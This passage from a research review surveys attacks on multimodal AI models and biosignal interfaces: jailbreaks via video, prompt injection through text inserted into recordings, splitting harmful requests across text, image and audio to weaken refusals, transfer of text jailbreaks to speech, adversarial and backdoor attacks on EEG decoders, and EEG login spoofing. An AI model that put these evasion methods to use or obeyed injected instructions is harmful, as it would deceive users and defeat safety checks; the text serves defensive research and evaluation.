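This is a large improvement for one extra image check, but the test favoured the filter. Kang and colleagues tried it only on videos that display the harmful request as text, so a single frame could reveal the whole request. If the text appeared for just two seconds of a ten-minute video, one random frame would catch it in about one of every 300 videos. Their comparison of defences also doesn't include how often each one refuses benign requests.

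Checking every sampled frame would solve the first problem but not all of them. *TempJail* (2026) describes a jailbreak based on when subtitles appear, and *SceneJail* (2026) describes one that leaves the request unchanged and alters the scene around it. If the words of a request appeared one after another, each frame could look harmless on its own, so a filter would have to read the sampled frames together and in order, as the model does.

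### What a composite safety score hides

Trust-videoLLMs, a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is much broader. It has 6,955 videos and 30 tasks, seven of them on safety. Some videos last more than half an hour, but the models read at most 64 frames from each, or about one every 28 seconds in a half-hour video.

The score for several of the safety tasks averages three measures: how often the model refuses, how free of toxic language its answers are, and how harmless another language model rates them. In one task, Wang and colleagues took 100 ordinary videos and replaced 10% to 20% of each with pornography, violence or hate speech. GPT-4o refused only 23% of the time but scored 73.2 out of 100. ShareGPT4Video refused 2% of the time and scored 66.9.

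A model that never noticed the inserted material could score (0 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 66.7 by describing the rest of the video politely. The score therefore cannot distinguish a model that missed the danger from one that recognised it and answered carefully. In a different task, identifying subtle dangers in 50 online videos, all but one of the models succeeded at most 16% of the time.

Averaging over attacks hides other differences. Claude 4 Sonnet's resistance score averaged 78.9 across four jailbreaks, but it scored 91.3 against one video jailbreak and 51.0 against a stronger version of it, which is the version an attacker would use.

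The published totals also do not always follow the published formula. The score for resisting manipulation should be the average of a model's jailbreak score and its accuracy at recognising deepfakes (videos altered to show something false). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.0 and 41.5 on these, which average 66.3, but its published total is 91.0. Nearly every other model's total also matches its jailbreak score alone. The best deepfake accuracy was only 55%, on a test where guessing would give 50%, so leaving out these results makes the models look safer.

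An overall failure rate can also make a model look worse than it is. Specialised advice, which Liu and colleagues describe as generally low-risk, makes up 8.5% of the requests in Video-SafetyBench but about two thirds of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on openly harmful requests. Results for each task and category are much more useful to a developer than a single total.

### Instructions inserted into a recording

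The victim of prompt injection through video is the user who asks a model about someone else's recording. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on two small open models, using a benchmark from *ARGUS* (2025). The attacker inserts a clip of white text on a black background at an arbitrary point in the video. The text is an instruction to ignore the user's question and output something else.

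Without a defence, the smaller model fully followed the text inserted in videos in 26.9% of cases and the larger one in 16.3%. For the smaller and larger models respectively, the rates were 8.5% and 8.0% for instructions spoken in audio, and 4.6% and 8.3% for text added to images. The injection also made the models less useful. The smaller one answered 38.0% of users' questions correctly on clean videos and 20.2% on altered ones.

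These figures do not prove that video is the easiest channel to attack, because the inserted text filled the whole frame in a video but only a block beside the picture in an image. Anyone watching the video would notice a black screen of instructions, so the attack mainly threatens people who ask for a summary without watching. Sampling can also make the attack fail, since a two-second insertion in the ten-minute example would reach the model only one time in five. Showing the text for longer would make it easier for people to notice.

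### Live cameras and long streams

Live assistants would give attackers more opportunities. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) describes smart glasses that send continuous video and speech to an AI system that can use online tools. A stranger could try to influence such a system by putting a poster or a phone screen in the camera's view, without touching the glasses or sending the wearer a file.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues provide little evidence about this risk because they used recorded videos and added the text digitally. Researchers have begun to study related problems. *Extended to Reality* (2026) studies prompt injection in three-dimensional environments, and *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) studies still images given to leading commercial models, with an attacker who controls only the image. *Repeat-After-Me* is relevant to assistants that read a user's screen, since a screen recording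 also reaches the model as a series of images. But its results may not apply to recordings, because the models in Kang and colleagues' study treated the same frames very differently as images and as video.

*VidDoS* (2026) does test a stream, but its attack aims to delay the system's answers. The attacker adds a pattern to every frame from a car's front camera to make the model produce very long answers. The system cannot start on a new frame until it finishes the previous answer, so delays accumulate. If frames arrive every second and each answer takes three seconds, the tenth answer comes 21 seconds after its frame. *VidDoS* uses 2.72 seconds as the time a driver needs to regain control. The test altered the frames after the camera had captured them, so it does not show that a roadside sign could do the same. Limiting answer length or discarding old frames would be obvious countermeasures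 to test.

Physical scenes are harder for an attacker to control than files. The attacker's text or object must be large enough to survive compression, face the camera and stay in view until the system samples a frame. If the camera is head-mounted, the attack may fail when the wearer turns their head. A useful experiment would vary distance, angle, lighting and time in view, and report how often the model acts on the instruction and how often bystanders notice it.

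False alarms are also more disruptive in streams. A filter that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 sounds accurate, but at one frame a second it would interrupt the wearer 3.6 times an hour. Tests on ten-second clips cannot show this, or whether an instruction the model received in the morning still affects its actions in the afternoon. Cao and colleagues left long videos to future work. For live systems, researchers could report false alarms and successful attacks per hour of use.

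Conflict between sound and picture also needs its own tests. Cao, Kang, Liu and their colleagues attacked models through pictures and text, and Hong and colleagues tested audio and video separately. None of them gave a model a soundtrack that contradicted the picture. If a camera shows a closed gate while a nearby loudspeaker announces that it is open, a robot's model has to resolve the contradiction. An attacker might need to control only the input to which the model gives more weight.

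## Laboratory attacks on biosignals

Users of brain-controlled and muscle-controlled devices can't check a doubtful signal the way they could listen to a recording or watch a video. Most never see the trace their device records, and few could interpret it. They can notice an attack only from what the system does next, so the harm depends heavily on what the system is for.

### Three uses and what their errors do

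Some people use EEG to spell words or steer a wheelchair. A common type of speller flashes letters on a screen and detects the P300, a rise in brain activity that peaks 300 to 600 milliseconds after a person sees the item they are waiting for. The user can see and delete a wrong letter, but a wheelchair that misreads an imagined movement turns the wrong way at once. The survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) describes the worst case as an attacker deliberately driving the user into danger.

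These systems also make many mistakes even when no one is attacking them. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes whole sentences without surgery and gets 61% of words right on average, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods, according to InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026). A user who normally sees about four in ten words wrong has little reason to suspect an attack when another error appears.

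Muscle signals control prosthetic hands and, more recently, computers through wristbands. A false signal could make a prosthetic hand drop what it is holding or make a computer register a click. The legal scholar Nita Farahany told The Record that Mark Zuckerberg had typed perhaps 45 to 50 words a minute with such a wristband. That is fast enough for everyday messages, so an attacker who could forge the signal might send messages in the wearer's name.

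The third use is reading a heart or brain recording to diagnose or identify someone. The person often has no chance to correct an error. Doctors may use EEG to assess whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, and that patient cannot object to a wrong result. Tapal and Bagley describe an attacker who alters a recording so that it resembles a sign of psychiatric illness, or so that the person recorded seems to have recognised something they never saw. When the recording serves as a login, an error can let a stranger into the owner's account or lock the owner out.

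An attacker can also stop a device from working. Bagley and colleagues expect neurotechnology companies to be targets of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key. They cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks on organisations of all kinds in the first nine months of 2025. If an attack disabled a speller, someone who can communicate only through it would be unable to do so until the maker restored the service.

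### What makes these signals different

People's brain signals differ so much that a decoder trained on one group often works poorly on someone new. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a model that recognised three emotional states with 87.0% accuracy in people whose earlier recordings it had learned from, but only 52.7% in new people, where guessing would score 33%. Many systems therefore need a calibration session with each user, which gives an attacker another opportunity to insert bad data. The natural variation also makes attacks harder to detect, because a sudden loss of accuracy could come from an attack, a tired wearer or an electrode that has moved.

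Data are also scarce. The three datasets in that study cover nine, 15 and 23 people. In a survey of artificial brain signals, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe existing recordings as limited, varied and sensitive, and present synthetic ones as a way to train better decoders. Better generators would presumably also help forgers. Tapal and Bagley think that convincingly synthesising a particular person's EEG from scratch is still an open problem, so they regard replayed and altered recordings as the more credible threat for now.

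To change a signal, an attacker must get in somewhere between the skin and the decoder. Bagley and colleagues list many ways to do this. Someone at a factory or in a delivery chain could replace a device's built-in software, and the change could survive a factory reset. An attacker within about a metre could interfere with a device using electromagnetic pulses from tools that cost less than a few hundred dollars. Manufacturers control most of these entry points, and *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) addresses its recommendations to them.

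NERVE, a study from September 2026, sorts attacks across the whole brain-computer interface into five kinds, adds 17 new instances, and introduces EEGle, a framework for testing the attacks. The researchers found that generative AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs. This matters most for attacks whose main obstacle is knowledge, such as computing a perturbation or writing software to alter a data stream. An attacker with an AI assistant still needs access to the headset, its wireless link or the computer it connects to.

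### Early attacks and the problem of timing

Zhang and Wu were the first to study adversarial attacks on EEG systems, in 2019. Meng and colleagues explain that Zhang and Wu placed the attacker between the signal processing and the decoder. By then the system has collected a whole trial, the few seconds of signal that it classifies together, so an attacker who already has access to the system's software can fit a perturbation exactly to that trial.

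Zhang and colleagues showed in *Tiny Noise, Big Mistakes* (2021) that perturbations too small to notice could make spellers produce text of the attacker's choice. The attack worked best when the attacker knew in advance when each trial would start. Tampering with the electrodes is harder still, because by the time a four-second trial is complete, its earlier readings have already gone to the decoder.

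An attacker can avoid this problem by preparing a change that does not depend on the trial. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) used a fixed pattern of short pulses, which an attacker can add during recording without knowing when the trial began. The researchers describe it as the first demonstration that contaminated training data could compromise an EEG system. The fixed pattern makes the live part of the attack much easier, but the attacker also needs access to the training process, as with other backdoors.

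In *Deep Learning Models for Electrocardiograms Are Susceptible to Adversarial Attack* (2020), Han, Hu and colleagues smoothed their changes to ECG traces so that the traces still looked natural to specialists, but a model for detecting abnormal heart rhythms misread them. Timing may be less of an obstacle for attacks on ECG and PPG than for attacks on brain or muscle signals. The heart beats about once a second, so an attacker could study one beat and prepare a change for the next. An imagined hand movement has no such regular rhythm, and a muscle-controlled device has to respond within a fraction of a second.

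These early studies attacked small models built for a single task. Their success rates are out of date, but an attacker working in real time today faces the same problems of access and timing.

### One public encoder, many private systems

Developers of EEG systems can now start from a foundation model, a large encoder that others have trained on many people's recordings and published. They adapt it with their own data and keep the result private. In August 2026 Cong and colleagues tested whether someone with only the public encoder can attack the private systems built on it.

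The attacker also has a few labelled recordings of the same task, usually 20 per class. The attacker uses these to learn how the encoder separates, say, an imagined left-hand movement from a right-hand one, and then computes a perturbation that pushes a recording away from its correct class. The perturbation changes each reading by at most a tenth of its channel's standard deviation. Query limits would not help, because the attacker never queries the target system.

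The attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.9 percentage points across 36 combinations of encoder, task and test method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class. It matters for seizure detection because only 9% of the segments in the seizure dataset contain a seizure, so a detector that never reported one would be right on 91% of segments but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

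Systems that kept the encoder unchanged and trained only a final layer lost 31.8 points on average, while those that retrained the whole model lost 14.0. The table shows results for the retrained systems when tested on people whose other recordings were in the training data, which is the most favourable case for a developer. Each cell gives balanced accuracy before and after the attack.

| Public encoder | Imagined movement (guessing: 25%) | Emotion (guessing: 33%) | Seizure (guessing: 50%) |
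|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 49.8% → 4.6% | 86.0% → 44.9% | 64.0% → 60.6% |
| Neuro-GPT | 50.2% → 26.0% | 73.7% → 64.1% | 85.5% → 63.4% |
| CBraMod | 56.4% → 49.0% | 87.0% → 72.5% | 81.8% → 77.4% |
| MIRepNet (movement only) | 70.5% → 10.6% | – | – |

Retraining protected the systems built on CBraMod fairly well and those built on LaBraM very unevenly. MIRepNet, an encoder trained specifically for imagined movement, gave the most accurate movement decoder but also lost the most accuracy. Cong and colleagues suggest that a specialised encoder keeps more of the structure that the attacker needs. The same structure makes the encoder useful for the developers' task.

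The overall average includes systems that barely worked before any attack. One seizure detector scored 54.0% on new patients, too low for any clinic to rely on. Some of the damage also reflects a general sensitivity to noise. Random noise of a similar size usually lowered scores by less than one point, but it lowered LaBraM's scores on the emotion data by 4 to 17 points.

Cong and colleagues worked only with stored recordings. They altered each one after the software had filtered and rescaled it, and they used the correct label to calculate the changes. A live attacker would need access at that stage and would have to guess what the user was trying to do, perhaps with the help of the public encoder. The attack can cause a movement decoder to make errors, but the attacker can't choose which ones, and so couldn't reliably make a wheelchair turn left.

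The labelled recordings are a smaller obstacle because they do not have to come from the target's own dataset. In a further test on imagined movement, they all came from one person in another dataset, recorded with different equipment. The attack still lowered accuracy by an average of 16.7 points, compared with 20.1 points when the examples came from the target's own dataset. However, the outside set had 74 examples per class instead of 20.

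Keeping the final model secret is therefore weak protection if its encoder is public. Chen and colleagues similarly found that attacks on voice agents prepared using open models worked on related commercial ones. If a clinic and a wheelchair maker adopted the same EEG encoder, an attacker who had studied it would find both systems easier to attack, though each task would need its own examples. Developers can also use the public encoder to run the attack on their own system before release, and the whole study needed only nine consumer graphics cards.

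### Logging in with a brain recording

Some researchers propose using EEG in place of a password. In September 2026 Tapal and Bagley tested this on six public datasets. Their main test system summarises how the activity at different electrodes rises and falls together, and compares the summary with the account owner's template. They set its threshold so that it should reject about one genuine login in ten.

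The attacker submits someone else's recording under the owner's name, learns only whether the system accepted it, and can try up to 1,000 alterations. The table shows the share of false logins the system accepted.

| What people did while recording | Another person's unaltered recording | With the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watched rapidly changing images or letters | 10.3% and 11.1% | 13.5% and 16.2% |
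| Rested | 81.2% to 89.6% | 76.0% to 85.7% |
| Imagined moving a hand | 0% and 7.4% | 0% and 5.4% |

With recordings made at rest, the system failed even without an attack, because one person's resting EEG varies so much from moment to moment that it overlaps with other people's. Altered recordings were slightly less likely to be accepted, so an impostor would do better to submit an unaltered one. A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, because at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, both rates were between 34.5% and 49.2%.

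In a separate test that used 31 electrodes common to all the datasets, systems enrolled on resting EEG accepted recordings of people doing other tasks 45.9% of the time. The attacker matched only technical properties, such as the signal's strength and frequency range. Anyone with a compatible EEG recording of any person would therefore have a good chance of getting in. Tapal and Bagley advise against using resting EEG for authentication, and they kept that advice after trying two other methods of comparing recordings.

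With one of those methods, the image-viewing systems accepted at most 0.1% of attacks, but they also rejected 78.5% of genuine logins on one dataset and 52.4% on the other.

Imagined movement was much more secure on average, but its security varied widely between people. A second type of attack had an average success rate of 11.4% on one of the movement datasets. It never succeeded against ten of the 20 people, but its success rates against six others were between 14% and 62%. A company that introduced such a login would need to identify the vulnerable users and offer them another method. Tapal and Bagley did not test an attacker who knows the system's internal workings.

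One proposal for logins based on viewing images is to show a fresh sequence each time. The system would check that the brain's responses match the new timing, so an old recording would fail. Tests should include an attacker who cuts up old responses and rearranges them to fit the sequence. A limit on failed logins would also remove much of the adaptive attacker's advantage, but would do little for a resting-EEG system that accepts most impostors on the first try.

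Tapal and Bagley point out that successful alterations leave unusual patterns across the electrodes, which the system could detect from statistics it already calculates, but they did not build such a detector. It would not help with resting EEG, where the impostor does not need to alter anything.

### Tests with real equipment and live people

There is less evidence from physical equipment, and much of it covers only one step of a possible attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) cites research in which someone intercepted, changed and forwarded the Bluetooth data from a consumer EEG headset. An encrypted link that also verifies the sender should prevent this. The research shows that an attacker can reach the data, but not that a carefully computed perturbation would still work once a user had put the headset on.

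Encryption does not help if a false signal enters the device before the data is encrypted. Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) report in *Brain-Hack* that they sent false brain waves into an EEG device by radio. This is the experiment with electrode wires that Bagley and colleagues describe. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues knew of no earlier remote attack on an EEG device at the level of the physical signal. On a wearer's head, the false signal would have to overpower or blend with real brain activity. Better shielding of the wires is an obvious countermeasure to test.

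An attacker may be able to disrupt a biosignal interface without touching the signal path. *Adversarial Stimuli* (2022) reports preliminary experiments in which the attacker changes what the user of a movement-controlled interface sees. This changes the brain's response, which the decoder may then misread. Verifying that the signal came from the right device would not detect this attack, because the signal is real. Defenders would have to protect the screen or monitor the user's surroundings.

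Researchers can also add noise to a live recording instead of computing a precise perturbation. *Framework for P300 wave detection and noise-based cyberattacks in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martínez Beltrán) provides open software for such experiments. Noise cannot easily make a speller produce a chosen word, but it may stop the speller from detecting the P300.

*Frequency Interception and Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Myoelectric-Computer Interface Signal Transmission* (Szczesniak, 2025) examines how an attacker might intercept and alter the data that a muscle-controlled interface transmits. Szczesniak argues that research on neural interfaces has concentrated on accuracy and usability and neglected security. Securing the transmission is a sensible first step because engineers already know how to protect a wireless link. Rejecting every unusual signal would be less practical because it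 would often block genuine commands as the wearer moved.

Tests on stored recordings leave out the user's reaction to an attack. When a wheelchair turns the wrong way, its user may concentrate harder, panic or stop trying, and each response changes the next few seconds of EEG. These changes might weaken the attack or make the decoder's mistakes worse. Researchers could study this safely with volunteers who steer a simulated wheelchair. They would need to compare the attack with an equal number of random errors, since users might react the same way to any loss of control.

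### Private facts in a signal

An attacker can extract information by changing what the user sees, without tampering with the signal. The P300, a brain response measurable with EEG, makes this possible because it differs when a person sees something meaningful to them. In principle, a malicious game with access to EEG data could show pictures of several banks and guess which one the player uses from the strongest response.

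*Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain* describes experiments from 2012 in which Martinovic and colleagues partly extracted private information from users' EEG, including PINs, dates of birth and the areas where people lived. In 2017 Martinovic, Mittal and colleagues studied a less noticeable version that shows images too briefly for users to be aware of them. Each image appears for under 13.3 milliseconds, about one refresh of a 75-hertz screen. Although these experiments are old, and extracting part of a PIN is far from reading someone's thoughts, they tested the whole attack on people, from showing a picture to inferring a private fact, which is not possible with stored recordings of unrelated tasks.

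An attacker could learn about a person's health from EEG without showing them hidden pictures. *Disease Detector* (Mandal and Saxena, 2025) studies whether an attacker could infer disease from EEG recorded by consumer headsets in different body postures. Hospitals already use EEG to help detect conditions such as epilepsy, so a cheaper headset could plausibly reveal some of the same information. A useful test would measure how accurately the attack infers disease in people whose recordings were not used to train it.

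Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, treat facts inferred from recordings as a growing part of the privacy risk, alongside leaks of the recordings themselves. Encryption protects a recording from outsiders but not from an app that the user has allowed to read it. One remedy is to keep the raw signal on the device and give apps only the decoded command. For example, a game that only uses the player's choice of left or right does not need 22 channels of EEG. Bagley and colleagues also mention a formal method for obscuring parts of a brain signal before it leaves the device. The method would have to remove the private information without damaging the commands, which may be difficult when both depend on the same brain response.

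### When a language model completes the signal

Language models can make a weak biosignal much more useful. Farahany gives the example of a system that decodes the word "close" and predicts "close the door". This saves the user effort, but it can also hide mistakes. A bad signal that would produce visible nonsense in a speller without prediction may instead become a fluent sentence that the user never intended. An attacker would then need to change only the first word or two, and the model could complete the sentence.

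The risk is greater if the output goes to an AI agent that can send messages or operate equipment. A text filter would pass "open the door" whether or not the user meant it. Researchers should therefore report how often the system takes an action the user did not intend, as well as how many words it gets wrong.

Asking the user to confirm each command helps with accidental errors. If a decoder produces a wrong command 10% of the time and independently misreads a "no" as a "yes" 10% of the time, only 1% of commands would lead to a wrong action. But an attacker who controls the EEG signal can also forge the "yes", so confirmation adds little protection against them. For actions that are hard to undo, the confirmation should come through a separate channel, such as a switch or an eye movement that a different sensor detects. For users who cannot move at all, a carer or a fixed limit on what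 the agent may do would have to serve the same purpose.

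## Refusals, filters and warnings built for text, tested on other inputs

Developers of text chatbots use refusal training, filters and written warnings in the model's instructions. Researchers have tested all three protections on speech, images and video. The tests don't cover biosignals, which rarely carry a request that a model could refuse.

### Refusals when a request arrives in one form

AdvBench-Omni, a test set by Wang and colleagues, gives the cleanest evidence on whether refusals hold beyond text, because its 520 harmful requests have the same wording in every format. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open omni-modal model from 2025, refused more than 90% of them whether they were given as text, speech, or an image or video of the written words.

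The word "refused" is slightly too strong here, because the judge, another language model, received only the answer and marked it safe if it was either a refusal or harmless.

Other tests of plain requests gave similar results. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found refusal rates above 91% for GPT-4o-Audio and every open model it covered, and no substantial loss of safety when requests moved from text to audio. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in written English and 92.1% in clean recordings. When users kept up a role-play or a logical trap over several turns, most models refused less than 15% of written requests. Spoken versions of these conversations did less damage because the models tended to give short refusals in audio and long, detailed answers in text.

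Plain spoken requests are therefore the easy case. It is unclear how much of this success comes from text training, because developers publish little about how they train omni-modal models, and some may have included spoken requests in safety training.

### Requests split between two inputs

Models refused much less reliably when Wang and colleagues split a request between input types, for example by putting most of it in text and the dangerous word in an image. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 83.7% of requests split between text and audio, 78.9% of those split between text and an image, and 74.2% of those split between text and video. MiniCPM-o-2.6, another open model, refused about 50% of split requests.

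To find out why, the team examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They averaged the hidden states for harmful written requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Earlier research on text models had found that a vector like this marks the direction in which a model's hidden state moves when it is about to refuse. For a new input with hidden state h, the strength of the refusal signal is

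p = (h − h₀) · v / ‖v‖²

where h₀ is the average for harmless requests. An input that resembles the average harmless request has a p of 0, and one that resembles the average harmful request has a p of 1.

For requests in a single form, p stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. For split requests, p rose to about 0.95 by layer 12, dropped abruptly, and recovered only to about 0.7.

A signal like this can weaken for split requests if their vector points in a different direction from the text vector or is shorter. Wang and colleagues computed a vector for each type of input and compared it with the text vector. The speech vector had almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.974, where 1 means identical) and the same length. The vectors for split requests had cosines of 0.73 to 0.86 and were only 45% to 72% as long as the text vector. The team calculated that length accounts for 88.3% of the variation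 in the signal and direction for 9.8%.

The vector may be shorter simply because split requests have similar text. A split request may read "make the thing in the image" whether or not the missing word is dangerous. The model's representations of harmful and harmless requests then become more similar, so the difference between their averages shrinks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a request may simply confuse the model, but reply that real attackers will split requests on purpose and that the pattern is too regular to be random confusion.

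A model that never worked out what the user wanted would have given a harmless answer, which the judge would have marked safe. In the cases counted as failures, the model therefore did put the request together, though perhaps too late for a refusal to form, and answered it. Researchers could test whether timing was the cause by repeating the full request in both inputs, which the team leaves to future work.

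The size of such gaps also depends on the judge. On other test sets, the team had a second judge, Llama Guard 3, rescore some of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers. The share rated safe rose from 57.9% to 100% for requests combining text and video, and from 52.5% to 72.1% for those combining text, an image and speech. The AdvBench-Omni results come from the first, stricter judge.

### Strengthening the refusal signal

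If the signal is too weak, adding to it should restore the refusals. Wang and colleagues added the text vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden states in layers 15 to 17 while the model processed split requests:

| Strength α | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 78.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 61.2% |

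A vector that combined information from all the input types did barely better than the text-only vector, with 92.4% of harmful requests refused at the lowest strength. The text-only result is a rare example of defence transfer in the strongest sense, because the team took the vector entirely from text and used it unchanged on other inputs. But that vector came from written versions of the same requests used to test it, so it might work less well on new ones.

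The team's full remedy, OmniSteer, uses small trained networks to choose the strength for each input. Across three models and eight datasets, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2%. It also made Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refuse more harmless requests, from 14% to 23% of written ones and from 14% to 24% of spoken ones. It did little for the most complex mixtures on MiniCPM-o-2.6, where the refusal rate rose only from 25.5% to 40.9% for requests combining text, an image and speech, and fell slightly for those combining text, video and speech. The networks also needed training examples with speech, images and video, so OmniSteer as a whole needs retraining to transfer to these inputs.

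### The alignment curse

Developers train omni-modal models so that a spoken sentence and its written version produce similar hidden states. This alignment lets a model use what it learned from text when someone speaks to it. In the same month as AdvBench-Omni, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, argued that it also carries over the weaknesses of text. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who developed AudioHijack.)

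Their argument has a mathematical core. Let P(audio) and P(text) be the distributions of hidden states that the same set of requests produces in each form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how different two distributions are and equals 0 when they are identical. If

KL( P(audio) ‖ P(text) ) ≤ δ

then

| Pr(unsafe answer to audio) − Pr(unsafe answer to text) | ≤ √(δ/2)

The proof has two steps. First, the answer depends on the input only through the hidden state, so the two chances of an unsafe answer can differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of hidden states. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to √(δ/2). This limit is uninformative when δ is 2 or more, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

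Chen, Yu and colleagues estimated δ for three text jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and scored the harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The third column follows from the formula, which also holds for averages of such scores.

| Text jailbreak | Estimated δ | Largest gap the formula allows | Score as text | Score read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
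| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The measured gaps for PAP (0.09) and AutoDAN-Turbo (0.25) are within the limits. ReNeLLM relies on the punctuation and layout of computer code, which a speech synthesiser drops or garbles. The estimates of δ may be too low, because the team first compressed each hidden state to 15 numbers, which can hide differences but not create them.

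Across five 2025 models, the three text jailbreaks averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 in writing and between 0.45 and 0.70 when read aloud. Even when read aloud, PAP, one of the three, did better than any attack in the comparison that was designed for audio, the best of which averaged 0.62.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Wang and colleagues found that refusals failed where the hidden states of split requests drifted away from those of text, which suggests that aligning the two more closely would make models safer. Chen, Yu and colleagues warn that close alignment spreads jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because alignment carries over the model's behavior on text, including its refusals and its failures to refuse.

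The two teams' results also agree where their tests overlap. Chen, Yu and colleagues mainly compare a complete written request with the same request read aloud, and Wang and colleagues found that complete spoken requests produce a refusal signal almost identical to that for text. Both teams saw models refuse most plain requests in both forms. In the alignment study, plain harmful requests scored 0.04 on average in text and 0.05 in speech. One of that study's audio attacks also splits the request, leaving a harmful word out of the text and spelling it aloud letter by letter. It scored 0.62 on average, which fits the finding that splitting a request weakens refusals, although the accompanying text may also have helped the attack.

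An appendix to *The Alignment Curse* gives the matching result for defences. If the chance of an unsafe answer to text is at most ε, the chance for audio is at most ε + √(δ/2). This guarantee is weak. If ε is 0.04 and δ is 0.02, the smallest δ in the table, the limit for audio is 0.14. Limiting the added risk to one percentage point would require a δ of 0.0002, a hundred times smaller. The result also does not protect against adversarial perturbations, which can push a recording's hidden states away from those of its transcript.

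Poor alignment between a model's text and audio states is not a useful defence either. On InteractiveOmni, where those states were far apart, PAP's score fell from 0.83 in writing to 0.35 in speech. But the model explicitly refused only 4% of the spoken versions. Its answers were less harmful mainly because they were vaguer or missed the point, and a model that handles speech this badly would probably serve honest users badly too.

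Research on ordinary tasks partly supports the link between alignment and behaviour. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that the gap between a model's performance on speech and on text varies linearly with how similar its internal representations of the two are. But *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that similar hidden states do not guarantee similar answers. All four models in its main comparison were less accurate on spoken questions than on matching written ones, and the size of the difference varied greatly by task. These results are consistent with the theorem, which requires the whole distributions to be close, but they mean that a developer can't infer safe behaviour on speech from a high similarity score.

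The design of the encoder and projector also affects whether refusals survive later training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) gave two models further training on harmless questions. For Audio Flamingo 3, training on recordings raised the attack success rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on transcripts of the same questions lowered it to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts usually weakened refusals more than recordings did. A company that adapts a model for its customers should therefore retest refusals with both spoken and written requests, even if its training data contains nothing harmful.

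### What a transcript filter misses

A text filter that reads transcripts can miss a dangerous request if the transcript gets the one dangerous word wrong. *AudioGuard* (2026) found that, because of such errors, training a filter on clean text is not enough, and that adding realistic transcription errors to the training data made it more reliable. The resulting filter correctly classified 93.6%, 95.9% and 86.2% of transcripts in three sets of speech recordings.

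Even a perfect transcript leaves out information that can matter for safety. For example, a question about medicines may need a different answer if the speaker is a small child. *AudioGuard* adds a second filter that works on the sound itself, and this filter accounted for most of the improvement on risks that are not in the words. Operators who reuse a text filter for speech therefore also need a way to check the sound.

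### A guard tested on inputs missing from its training

Another approach is to build one guard model for every type of input. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained such a guard on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video, audio and text–image pairs. It labels an input safe or unsafe and writes out its reasons. (Verma and colleagues gave the same name to a different system in May 2025 and later published it as MultiGuard.)

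Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer directly. They trained four versions of the guard, leaving out a different modality each time, and tested each version on the modality it had missed. They scored the guards with F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of harmful inputs that the guard catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Input | F1 when training included it | F1 when training left it out |
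|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The published averages are 81.8 and 79.4, but these match the averages for text, images and video only. With audio included, the averages are about 77.5 and 75.8. Either way, leaving out a modality lowered the guard's average by only about two points.

One of the two audio datasets consists of written requests read by a speech synthesiser. The version trained without text did badly on it, which lowered the average for the versions trained with audio and made leaving audio out of training appear to improve audio scores slightly. Training on harmful text evidently helps a guard with the same text read aloud. Real speech may be much harder. The complete 7-billion-parameter guard scored 87.8 on the synthetic readings but 43.7 on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech, although differences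 in content and in the share of harmful recordings probably explain part of that gap.

The underlying model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could already process all four modalities before Zhu and colleagues began the safety training. That training left out harmful examples in one modality, but the guard already had an encoder for that modality and could relate it to text. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a similar guard to work on EEG, for which the model has no encoder.

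Other guards have transferred badly. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checks conversations about images, classified every image as safe when Zhu and colleagues gave it images without any conversation. Its accuracy was 64.2% because most of the images were safe, but its F1 score was zero. Wang and colleagues trained OmniGuard, a guard by Verma and colleagues, on speech and on images with text. Adding it to the model Baichuan-Omni raised the share of harmless written requests the model refused from 27% to 82%. Wang and colleagues chose the settings and were comparing OmniGuard with their own method, so a more careful set-up might do better.

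### A guard on ten audio-language models

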